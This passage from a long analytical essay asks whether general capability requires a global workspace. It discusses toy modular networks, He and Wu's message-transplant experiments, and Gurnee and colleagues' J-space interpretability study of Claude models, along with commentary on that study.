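- If the message only names Bill, the receiver looks him up in its own records and answers "hospital".

"Hospital", which He and Wu call the hybrid answer, is wrong in both worlds, and the model can hardly reach it without combining the two sources. An ordinary transplant wouldn't distinguish recombination from relay, because researchers usually choose two worlds that differ only in who has the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both, so recombination and relay would give the same answer.

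The four copies gave the hybrid answer in 97.2 per cent of cases after the transplant and in 0.4 per cent without it. They repeated the other world's answer 1 per cent of the time. He and Wu also checked the test on four small networks they had built to allow either only relay or only recombination. The test identified the right one in all 4,096 cases.

Two further tests show that the broadcast works almost entirely by determining whose record the receiver looks up. He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's original look-up, the one for Jeff, and the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and put in only the look-up for Bill, which reproduced the effect of the transplant in 2,047 cases.

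In a separate version, one module stored who held each object, and three receivers stored people's places, colours and access rights. Transplanting a single message made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers at once in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent normally. This is the experiments' best evidence for what makes a broadcast global, because three modules used the same message and each derived different information from it.

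### Workspaces that carry finished answers or nothing useful

Other networks of the same general kind used their workspace very differently.

| System | Right answers | With the broadcast off | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main copies | 2,006 of 2,048 | 488 | Hybrid answer in 1,990 |
| Network trained towards relay | 511 of 512 | 45 | Other world's answer in 511 |
| Its twin, with intact training records | 512 of 512 | 121 | Hybrid answer in 512 |
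| Two networks in which one module reads everything | 2,048 of 2,048 | 2,048 | No answer changes |

The second and third networks in the table have the same design, in which the sending module can read all the records and so could send either the holder's name or the whole answer. They differed only in their training data. He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records while training one network, which made those records useless for finding the answer. That network learned to relay the whole answer, while the other learned to send the name for the receiver to recombine with its own records. Measuring accuracy or switching off the workspace would not have distinguished the two networks, and an ordinary transplant gave identical results for both.

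The design allowed both relay and recombination, and the training data determined which one a network used. He and Wu trained four more networks with scrambled records in only a quarter of the relevant examples. All four relied mainly on relay, giving the other world's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Networks with intact records kept recombining even when one module could see everything and could have done the job alone.

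The two networks in the last row pose the biggest problem for anyone who uses a checklist. They have four modules, a limited workspace, competition and a broadcast to every module. They answer questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up. He and Wu switched off the broadcast, and in another test replaced it with one from a different question. No answer changed in either test. One module could read the whole story, so it worked out each answer in its own steps, without needing the others.

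The workspace in these networks did have some use, because it held results that the output read directly. With that link cut, the networks gave 405 fewer correct answers out of 2,048. The checklist doesn't require any module to use what it receives, so these networks can have a global workspace even if its broadcast makes no difference to what they can do. A critic could object, though, that modules with no access to the story hardly count as specialised.

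Hand-built agents such as CMattie had explicit rules for responding to a broadcast, so their builders could look up what a message was for. A trained network has no such rules to read, so researchers have to intervene in the network to find out what a message is for.

### Direct links and second routes

Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu added a second connection between the two modules with records and trained two networks with the workspace switched off in half of the examples, so that the networks learned to work with either route. With the workspace off after training, the networks lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. But transplanting one message moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, while random noise of the same size moved only 3 and 2, so the networks were using the workspace even though they could do without it.

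The result also depended on how He and Wu removed the workspace. Replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated question reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, because the networks had learned to work without a broadcast but not with a misleading one. Researchers who remove a workspace to measure its value therefore have to check whether something else takes over, and what the system receives in place of the broadcast.

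In another variant, the modules had direct links. Each module selected information from the others' separate messages, with no shared store and no single message sent to all of them. The transplant worked here too, and the two networks gave the hybrid answer in 410 and 399 of 512 cases. Two ordinary workspace models that He and Wu had trained on the same number of word sets, though not the same ones, each gave it in 332 of those 512 cases. Recombination therefore doesn't require a global workspace, at least when so few modules contribute information.

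Competition also mattered little. He and Wu trained versions in which every message always had the same weight, and these versions answered 2,001 of 2,048 questions correctly, almost as many as the main copies. In a set of models with the normal competition, the message that mattered had over 95 per cent of the weight on average at the decisive moment, and the weights hardly varied from one question to another, so the modules had learned something close to a fixed timetable.

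They also applied the transplant to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model that no workspace had been built into. The model first named the owner of an object and then had to find that person's locker code in a table. Changing its internal record of the name raised the number of hybrid answers, which combine a name from one place with a code from another, from 12 to 71 out of 128.

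These variants aren't evidence against using a workspace in larger systems. With only two modules that hold records, a direct link is the simplest solution, and a competition has little to choose between. The saving that Goyal and colleagues describe appears only when many modules need to reach one another. In this task, though, the benefit came from dividing the knowledge between modules and letting a message steer what the receiver looks up. A limited shared store was one way to do this.

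### Six types of question

The main model is more flexible than the charger robot in that it can handle facts that did not appear in its training. He and Wu chose 534 questions whose combination of object, person and place had never occurred in training, and the model got 517 of them right. They then tested it without retraining on worlds with eight objects, eight people and eight places, twice as many of each as in training. It correctly answered 973 of 1,024 questions that needed both kinds of record.

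The model can answer only six types of question. Four need a single record: where a person is, who is in a place, what a person holds and who holds an object. The other two link records to find where an object is or which object is in a place. He and Wu fixed in advance which module answers each type. A new question such as "Are Jeff and Bill in the same place?" requires only a comparison of two records in the same module, but no module is assigned to answer it and the model was never trained to compare records.

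He and Wu have shown that the model's modules use what they receive, which is a far stricter requirement than any checklist sets. The model can still do only what its designers built it to do. To get answers about colours and access rights, they had to build a version with new receivers and train it from the start.

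## Capable systems without a designed workspace

Showing that general capability doesn't require a workspace would take a system with broad abilities and no workspace. Toy systems can't show this, however many are built, because they have a workspace and lack general capability. According to Albantakis, one use of toy models is to find the minimal conditions for an outcome. But a toy model can do this only for outcomes it produces, and none produces general capability.

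### Three meanings of "necessary"

The strongest version of the claim is that no possible system, however large or inefficient, could be generally capable without a workspace.

A weaker version of the claim is that a workspace is necessary in practice, meaning that no system without one could reach the same ability within a given limit on resources, such as the memory, computing power and training data used for a large present-day model. This version is vague until someone specifies the limit.

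In the third version, a workspace is necessary as a designed part, meaning that a machine can become generally capable only if somebody builds a workspace into it on purpose. This claim could be false even if the second is true, because training might produce a workspace that nobody planned.

### A table with 2,304 entries

The question "Where is this object?" is enough to test the first version. Take a world like the one He and Wu use, with four objects, four people and four places. Each person holds one object and is alone in one place. There are 4! = 24 ways to hand out the objects, 24 ways to place the people, and 4 objects to ask about. A table with one row for every combination therefore has

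4! × 4! × 4 = 2,304 entries,

and each entry is the name of a place. A program that finds the right row and prints the entry always gives the correct answer. It has no modules, no competition and no broadcast.

With eight objects, eight people and eight places, the table needs 8! × 8! × 8 entries, or about 13 billion. Adding a ninth of each would make it about 91 times larger.

In principle, a table could also replace a machine that holds conversations, provided that the conversations have a maximum length. So a workspace is not necessary in principle, at least if we judge capability by behaviour alone. A critic could reasonably object that whoever filled in the table had to work out every answer first, and that the general capability belongs to them. Even without that objection, we could learn nothing from the table about machines that anyone could build, because it would be far too large.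 There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

### A direct link between two modules

A system can answer the same question with far fewer resources. As in He and Wu's model, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, but the first now sends the holder's name directly to the second. If h(x) is the holder of object x and p(y) is the place of person y, the answer is p(h(x)). Together, the two modules store eight facts for the small world and sixteen for the large one. The message only has to identify one person, which takes two bits with four people and three with eight.

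Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "pairwise architecture" for this kind of design, in which modules send information directly to one another, and contrast it with a workspace. This example has only one sender and one receiver, so there is no competition or broadcast. He and Wu trained two small networks of almost exactly this kind to calibrate their transplant test, and both correctly answered every question of this sort about worlds held back from training. Their larger model also learned to work without its workspace when it had a second route between modules.

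For this question, a workspace isn't necessary in practice either. But the link runs only one way. To answer "Which object is in the kitchen?" the second module has to go first, so the builder must add a link in the other direction. A system with dozens of modules would need many links, and a workspace might reduce that number. The two-module system also has about as little general capability as the charger robot, so testing the practical claim properly requires a system that can do many different things.

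### Language models and the early verdicts on them

Large language models are the obvious candidates. In a study published in July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted fourteen tasks without being rebuilt between them. It translated, summarised, wrote sonnets, decoded Caesar ciphers (which shift every letter by a fixed number of places), solved school mathematics problems and answered exam questions. Whether such models are fully general is debatable, but they are far closer to it than any toy system.

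Nobody designed capable language models around a workspace. They are Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, and the last layer's version determines the next token. The residual stream is a kind of shared store, so people have asked whether it is a workspace.

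When Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up their four conditions for a global workspace in 2023, they considered whether transformers have one and answered mostly no. The residual stream is as wide as what the layers write into it, so there is no bottleneck. Information also moves only to later layers, so it doesn't reach every module. They rated the Perceiver higher because it compresses its inputs into a smaller store whose contents affect what it takes in next. But they thought it lacked global broadcast, since nothing returns to the modules that supply the input. Juliani and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that the Perceiver has a functional workspace. Their list required only that information reach the relevant modules, which explains at least part of the disagreement.

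The list has since changed. Butlin, Long and eighteen others published a new paper on the indicators in 2026. In a commentary that year, Butlin, Long and two others restated the four workspace conditions, requiring modules to be "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". The charger robot's heat module would fail that requirement.

### A search for what the model could say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) is a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Psychologists study consciousness by asking people what they can report. Starting from this approach, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that make a language model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text.

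Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged these effects over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(final layer)/∂(this layer).

Multiplying the residual stream by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose words, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this internal state tends to make the model output. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

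The method guarantees only a connection with speech, so it was surprising that the model also uses the J-space for reasoning it never puts into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

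He and Wu's distinction between relay and recombination applies here, because the pattern for "ant" might simply contain the number 6. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers computed the number from the animal.

They tested broadcast by making the same swap while the model answered different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave to the correct ones for China. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens doesn't find the pattern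 it uses for them.

### Which conditions the models meet

| Condition | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Many parts of the network read from and write to the J-space | No sign of clearly separate, specialised modules |
| Limited workspace | About 25 directions active at once, with at most 10 per cent of the variation in the residual stream | The lens may miss ideas that have no one-token name |
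| Global broadcast | One swapped concept can change many kinds of answer, and later layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones | Content reaches only later layers and later tokens, and "all modules" has no clear meaning |
| State-dependent attention | Intermediate results lead to later ones, and the question asked affects what enters | Nobody knows the mechanism that controls entry |

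The limit on capacity is tighter than the figure of 25 suggests. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared after a few words, including animals not yet listed. So the model seems to represent the idea "animals", spread over many tokens. That representation disappeared within a few words when the list moved on to colours.

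In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the neural version of the theory, welcomed the study as a landmark. Their main reservation in a first draft was that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they fed the model blends of two country names, ranging from all one to all the other. In the early layers, activity followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, activity settled on one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache count this in the model's favour. The switch resembles ignition, but Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether entry to the J-space involves the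 sharp competition found in the brain.

Another difference is that the brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, whereas a Transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the layers may partly substitute for a loop, since they perform several steps in sequence, and that the model creates a longer loop whenever it reads its own output.

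Butlin and Long, with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, were more sceptical. Their reply in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, separates three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, in that the model can report them and reason with them. They find the evidence for this strong. The next is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what happens afterwards. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The representations might instead become accessible in separate ways, some because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The lens would still pick them all out because they all affect what the model says. The strongest claim is that the stream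 is a workspace as the theory describes it, with modules that all receive the same broadcast. They think a Transformer may have no modules in the required sense, only circuits that vary widely in how complex and how separate they are.

The four of them also doubt the capacity estimate. "Prompt injection" is one idea but appears in the lens as two tokens, and some ideas may not appear at all, so the real store could hold more than the J-space does. Dehaene and Naccache worried instead that 25 is too high, because several tokens can describe one thing. Both concerns could be right, since the lens may count some ideas several times and miss others.

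Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the basic findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The article adds that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

### What happens to the counterexample

If Claude has a global workspace, the best counterexample to the claim that general capability requires one becomes much weaker. Whether Claude has one depends on how strictly "global workspace" is defined.

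If a workspace is only a small store that many parts of a system read, Claude and the charger robot both have one, so a workspace isn't sufficient for general capability. A stricter definition, which requires sophisticated modules that all receive the broadcast, excludes the robot. On present evidence it may also exclude Claude, which would then be a capable system without a workspace. A theorist who holds that a workspace is both necessary and sufficient needs a definition that includes Claude and excludes the robot without referring to what either can do. That definition would also have to exclude CMattie and IDA, whose modules did much more than the robot's.

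The claim about designed parts fails on either definition, because Claude either has no workspace or has one that training produced. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space even in a model that had learned only to predict text and had not yet been trained as an assistant. However, the designers did provide the residual stream, a shared channel that every layer can use, which may make it easier for training to produce a workspace. The result doesn't show that a workspace would emerge in a network without such a channel.

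### Whether the workspace produces the capability

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the J-space. At each token, they deleted its ten most active directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The deletions barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding an answer in a given passage.

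Without its J-space, Claude still did well on the exam questions, and it kept much more of its ability at school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which goes further than these results. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing out the steps leaves the model less to hold internally. A defender of the theory could reply that the page then acts as the workspace, since everything the model writes is available to its later steps. That may be right, but the page has no tight bottleneck, and a person could use a page in the same way.

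The larger problem, which Phua's ablations also had, is that deleting the J-space deletes the intermediate results. The two directly linked modules have no workspace, and they would also fail if their intermediate results were deleted. So the experiment doesn't show that Claude's reasoning depends on the store being small or on many parts of the network reading it.

In an experiment that comes closer to testing broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the one per cent of attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) that pass on J-space content most strongly and faithfully. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But when they planted a concept in the model and asked whether it noticed anything, it named the concept 9 per cent of the time instead of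 54 per cent. This is good evidence that the model's reports depend on these heads. Repeating the experiment with translation or two-step questions would provide more evidence about capability.

The claim that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't also risks being circular. In some experiments the contrast is clear in advance. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in but still continued the passage in Spanish. For many other tasks, nobody can predict whether they will need the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't. Under that definition, flexible tasks would need the J-space whatever the experiments found.

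Dehaene and Naccache go further and suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, on which brains and machines converge. If many unrelated systems developed a workspace whenever they became flexible, that would be a strong reason to think it necessary in practice. So far the evidence comes from brains and a few language models, which aren't independent cases because the models learned from text that people wrote. Researchers also looked specifically for a workspace in the models, and haven't made a comparable search for capable systems that lack one.

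Studying models during training could provide better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space appears as a model learns, whether it appears suddenly, or whether small models have a weaker one. The case that capable models need a workspace in practice would be much stronger if the J-space regularly appeared just before a model began to answer two-step questions, and if models that researchers prevented from forming one never learned to answer them with the same resources. If those models learned to answer them anyway, they would be a counterexample, which the toy systems can't provide.

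## Further conditions that might tie a workspace to general capability

Toy systems have a workspace but very little capability. Language models are very capable and may also have a workspace. If workspaces and capability are connected, some further condition must separate language models from toy systems. To find that condition, we can start with what a workspace is supposed to do.

### The functions of a workspace

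Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credit the workspace with four functions, which they draw from Baars and call classification, coherence, coordination and correction.

Classification means putting important information ahead of the rest. Modules may offer many readings of a scene, each with some probability, but an animal can carry out only one course of action. Coherence means settling on one consistent picture. The "impossible trident", a drawing whose parts cannot belong to a single object, allows no such picture, so the viewer's impression keeps changing as their eyes move along the prongs. An agent whose whole view of the world changed like that would struggle to carry out a plan. Coordination means that one module's result reaches the others, and that the current contents of the workspace influence which module contributes next.

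The evidence for correction includes a 1979 experiment by Langer and Imber. Two groups, labelled "Bosses" and "Assistants", did the same coding task, and the experimenters told the Assistants they were bad at it. The groups did equally well while the task still required conscious attention, but the Assistants did worse once practice had made it automatic. Baars's explanation is that people who can observe their own performance can reject misleading feedback. But people have much more than a workspace, so the experiment can't show that broadcast lets them do this. Phua's agent had a workspace and still needed an extra self-model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

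Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that classification needs only competition between signals, while the other three functions also need processing in the workspace and a selection that depends on its contents. All four are ways of managing skills that the modules already have, rather than skills themselves, such as translating or navigating.

Juliani and colleagues make a broader case in their paper on conscious function and general intelligence, using the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Chollet defines it as how quickly a system acquires new skills relative to the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. A program that plays one game superbly after millions of rounds may therefore be less intelligent than a person who plays it passably after ten.

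Their main example is mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in a past or future situation and act in it. They argue that it requires three things, none of which is sufficient alone: a workspace to select and share information, a simulator to generate coherent imagined experience, and a model of the agent's own attention so that it can change what it attends to. They expect an agent that has a workspace and a simulator without a model of attention to try out actions in familiar surroundings but plan poorly for future needs.

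Shanahan's robot, which rehearses a turn before making it, has roughly this combination. It is extremely narrow, probably more because it has only three trained rehearsals to draw on than because it lacks a model of attention. Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that range matters, and expect an agent capable of mental time travel across Atari games to be far more intelligent than one limited to simple grid worlds. Two agents could thus have all three components and differ enormously in capability. The argument also rests on an analysis of what mental time travel involves, not on experiments that remove one component at a time.

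### Finding what is relevant

A general-purpose mind facing a new problem must find the few relevant facts among everything it knows. Shanahan and Baars (2005) argue in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* that a workspace makes this possible.

The frame problem began in 1969 as a difficulty for programs that reason in formal logic. Painting a chair changes its colour but not its shape, and it doesn't affect unrelated things, yet the program needs some way to infer each of these facts. A general rule that things stay as they are needs exceptions, and nobody thinks of them all in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour although moving things normally doesn't.

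Logicians more or less solved that version in the 1990s, but philosophers had found a wider one. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch an object from a room where the object sits on a wagon with a bomb. One model of the robot pulls out the wagon without considering that the bomb will come too. The next tries to work out every consequence of its actions, and the bomb explodes while it is still proving that the walls will keep their colour. A third keeps listing facts it should ignore. Jerry Fodor concluded that cognitive science could not explain reasoning by analogy, in which any piece of knowledge might matter.

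Shanahan and Baars reply that a large store of knowledge need not be slow to search. A program can find one of n items in a balanced, ordered tree in about log₂ n steps, or about 30 steps for a billion items. Brains don't use such trees, so Shanahan and Baars propose that many specialists search in parallel. When someone looks at an inkblot, specialists for faces, butterflies and elephants all check it at the same time, and those that find a match compete for the workspace. With 1,000 specialists, this takes one parallel step and a competition instead of up to 1,000 checks in a row.

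This answers the worry about time well, but it is less successful at explaining how a system knows what is relevant. In one implementation that Shanahan and Baars suggest, each specialist rates its own relevance and the highest rating wins. The charger robot works the same way, and when its charger beeps, the light module wrongly gives itself the highest rating. The workspace can let a good judgement of relevance win only if a module makes one.

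Shanahan and Baars also compare their proposal with computer models of analogy. A model called ARCS searches n stored cases for one that resembles the current problem. Its worst-case running time grows with n²m⁴, where m is the size of the largest case, so doubling n multiplies the time by four and doubling m multiplies it by sixteen. Shanahan and Baars concede that ARCS gives their argument only modest support. A model called LISA fits their proposal better, because it retrieves possible matches in parallel and then compares them with the problem piece by piece, much as modules work in parallel and a workspace works serially. This similarity makes that division of labour plausible for analogy, but it doesn't test whether broadcasting the result helps.

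### Counting the connections

A workspace can also reduce wiring. If each of N modules has a one-way link to every other, the system needs N(N − 1) links. With a workspace, each module needs only one link to the workspace and one from it, for a total of 2N.

| Modules | Direct links | Links through a workspace | Extra direct links for one more module | Extra workspace links for one more module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
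| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

A workspace therefore saves no links in a toy system with three modules. The charger robot needs more links with a workspace than without one. Its three sensor modules send messages to the workspace and all four modules receive them, which takes seven links. Three direct links, from battery to light, from light to wheels and from heat to wheels, would carry every message that another module has a rule for.

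Even in a large system, a workspace that saves links can be slower. If each of 100 modules has something that the other 99 need, direct links can carry it all at once in 9,900 transfers. A workspace that holds one message at a time takes 100 rounds and uses 200 links in each, or 20,000 transfers. The workspace is more efficient only if few of the messages matter at any moment.

The saving in links also doesn't depend on a bottleneck, since the workspace needs 2N links whether it holds one message or ten thousand. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly say that an arbitrarily large workspace could still share information efficiently. Size does matter in the network of Goyal and colleagues, because it compares each module with every slot. With 100 modules, fifty slots would need 2 × 100 × 50 = 10,000 comparisons, as many as comparing the modules directly. Butlin and colleagues give the bottleneck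 another purpose, to force the system to learn compact representations that combine several senses.

The count explains why a workspace could be useful in a large system but not in a toy one. A workspace still isn't necessary, because a computer can easily handle 9,900 links.

### Four tests for a further condition

A condition that ties a workspace to general capability has to do more than exclude the charger robot. It should pass four tests:

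- Independence: we can define the condition without mentioning general capability.
- Exclusion: toy systems don't meet it.
- Coverage: capable systems do meet it.
- Effect: changing this condition alone changes what the system can do.

Without independence, the link between the condition and capability would be true by definition. Exclusion and coverage are not enough, because toy systems and capable ones differ in many ways. For example, requiring a billion connections would exclude the charger robot and cover both brains and large language models, but it fails on effect because a billion idle connections wouldn't help the robot reach its charger.

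Researchers would need to test a condition's effect on capability both with and without a workspace, in case the condition explains the capability on its own.

They would also have to be careful when measuring a component's effect by switching it off. He and Wu calculated that, on questions that need two kinds of record, the best possible strategy would get between 46 and 53 per cent right if the answering module had only its own records. With the workspace off, the trained copies of their model got only 21 to 27 per cent, down from 98. Roughly a third of the drop therefore came from the model having learned to rely on its workspace, not from the missing information. Training a separate system without the workspace would give a fairer comparison.

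### More and better modules

VanRullen and Kanai expected a workspace to give flexibility only when it had enough diverse modules. The number of possible combinations supports this expectation. A hundred modules can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Nobody could plan for every combination, but a workspace makes them all available. The charger robot has so few combinations that its builder can wire up the useful ones by hand.

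A sceptic can object that this condition already assumes general capability. If a system has a good module for every kind of task, the modules make it general and the workspace only connects them. Researchers can answer this objection by judging each module on its own narrow task, then testing the whole system on tasks that no module can do alone. This keeps the condition independent of general capability, and success on those tasks would have to come from the modules working together.

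Coverage is harder to establish. Researchers have found no clearly separate modules in language models, so either capable systems can do without them or "module" must mean any part of a network that has become specialised. The evidence on effect comes from systems that are too small. He and Wu's networks did at least as well with direct links as with a workspace, but only two of their modules held any records. An informative experiment would add modules to two otherwise similar systems, one with a workspace and one with direct links, to test whether the gap between them grows.

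### Messages that can express something new

Some philosophers think that conscious experience needs rich content, meaning fine detail. Baars illustrates this richness with the example of raising one's eyebrows. People have hardly any idea which muscles they are using, but they see the movement in detail if they watch in a mirror.

Being able to combine parts of a message probably matters more for capability than how detailed the message is. The charger robot has four fixed messages. A code with 20 subjects, 20 verbs and 20 objects has 60 parts and can express 20³ = 8,000 messages, most of which the system may never have sent. Shanahan's robot has detailed images but can't rearrange their parts to represent a new situation.

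This condition is easy to define without mentioning capability, and people and language models both meet it. However, an ordinary database also accepts a huge variety of combined queries, and it has little general capability. A new message is also useless to a module that can't interpret it. A stricter version would require modules to respond correctly to combinations they have never received. He and Wu's model comes close to meeting this version but answers only six types of question, so combinable messages are not enough if they cover a small range of subjects.

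How to widen the range of the messages is an open question. Shanahan and Baars mention proposals to use either natural language or a format based on perception, and say that their argument doesn't depend on the choice. The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss store everything as sentences, so their common format can express almost anything, but the agents can use those sentences only because a language model can already interpret them.

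Another candidate is the learned common code that VanRullen and Kanai proposed. To show that training isn't essential to consciousness, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a machine that instantly assembles an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would be conscious even though its brain had never been trained. It would also be as capable as the original, so training isn't essential to capability either. The relevant condition is therefore having a common code, whether or not the system learned it.

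Training may still be the only practical way to get a sufficiently rich code, because nobody knows how to write one by hand. But requiring a learned code doesn't exclude simple systems, since the small networks of Devillers and colleagues share one and are nowhere near generally capable.

### Holding information and working on it

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the workspace to maintain and process its contents, as people do when they rotate a shape in their mind or silently repeat a phone number. For language agents, they suggest a "refresh" step that rescores everything in the workspace and discards items that score too low compared with the new items, for example below their median.

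In its simplest form, this condition doesn't exclude the toy systems. On a generous reading, the six-neuron network meets it by holding a signal and combining it with another. A defender of the condition could require more storage and more elaborate processing, and would have a reason besides excluding small networks, since some simple tasks need more memory than those networks have. But that memory doesn't have to be in the workspace. It could be in a module, or on a page that the system rereads.

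Some tasks hardly need the workspace to maintain anything. He and Wu's model erases its internal states and the contents of its workspace after every word, then starts again from the question and the answer so far. It still gets nearly all its questions right. A system that plans a journey over several days would need much more memory. Researchers would have to compare memory in the workspace with the same amount elsewhere to find out whether it matters where that memory is.

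Another condition could require long chains of queries. With four modules there are 4² = 16 possible chains of two queries. With ten modules there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible chains of ten queries. No builder could write a rule for each one, so a system that used them well would have to choose its own steps.

A system can make long chains of queries without being generally capable, though. The charger robot's builder could add a module that subtracts one from any number it receives and returns the result. Starting from a million, the robot would make a million queries, each dependent on the last, and be no more capable than before. Long chains also accumulate errors. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Long chains are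 therefore useful only if the modules are very reliable or the system can correct its mistakes.

A defender might count only the chains that a system successfully puts together for new tasks, but that would measure general capability directly. A better measure might be the number of different chains a system uses across a fixed set of tasks, whether or not it succeeds. The countdown would add only one chain to this count, and researchers could record the count before marking any answers.

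### Learning and adding modules

Shanahan and Baars list four engineering advantages of a workspace. It suits parallel hardware, keeps working when one process fails, supports different kinds of processing, and lets engineers add new processes without modifying existing ones. The last seems most relevant to a system that must handle tasks nobody foresaw.

A system has to learn what a new module is good for before it can use it. Connecting the module is not enough, as in the case of the charger robot's microphone.

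Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the earlier Perceiver paper's requirement that the set of modules change. They say that a conscious person whose modules were permanently fixed would remain conscious, and would at most have a smaller range of possible experiences. This objection doesn't carry over to capability, because a system whose range has shrunk has lost some of its generality.

Learning may be too close to general capability to help explain it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. We could avoid this problem by requiring a specific mechanism, such as modules that change their responses after errors. But Dehaene's Stroop network also learns from its errors, and it learns only which of its existing responses to favour.

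It is also unclear whether capable systems must keep learning. A language model can take on a new task while its connections stay fixed. Juliani and colleagues noted in 2022 that GPT-3, an early large language model, could do language tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. One could call that learning from the prompt and count it towards coverage, but changing connections would no longer explain it.

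The number of links suggests a direct test of whether a workspace helps with learning. A system with 100 modules needs 200 new direct links to fully connect another module, and it may have to learn how to use each one. With a workspace, it needs only two. If, after the same amount of training, a new module became useful much sooner in the workspace system, this would tie the workspace to the ability to acquire new skills.

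### Recombination

Anyone can run He and Wu's test of recombination without deciding how capable the system is. But the charger robot can pass a simple version of it.

Suppose the robot's battery is full and the lamp is on its left, with readings of 0.5 for heat, 0.1 for the battery and 0.15 for light. "Too warm" wins the first step and also the next, because the heat module's reduced bid of 0.2 still beats the others, so the robot keeps backing away. In a second room, the battery is low and the lamp is on the right. Replacing the robot's first broadcast in the first room with "battery low" from the second raises the light module's bid to 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55. This beats the heat module's bid of 0.5, so the robot turns left.

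If the robot had ignored the transplanted message, it would have backed away, and if it had relayed an answer from the other room, it would have turned right. It turned left because the light module combined the message with its own reading. This ability is much weaker than that of He and Wu's model, since the message only determines whether the light module wins and doesn't select one record from several. Still, requiring recombination doesn't by itself exclude the toys.

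The test of effect gives another reason for caution, because He and Wu's relay network answered questions about as well as a matching network that recombined information. Relaying works just as well as recombining when one module has access to all the information it requires.

A defender can fairly reply that real problems are rarely like this. No module in a large system contains all the knowledge, and a module can relay an answer only if another module has already produced it. Recombination is therefore important when knowledge is divided, but the amount of knowledge then matters as much as the ability to combine it. He and Wu's direct-link networks also recombined, so the condition isn't specific to workspaces.

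### Thought, agency and a point of view

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several candidates for X, the ingredient that small systems might lack, including the capacities to represent, to think and to act as an agent. They think language agents probably have all three.

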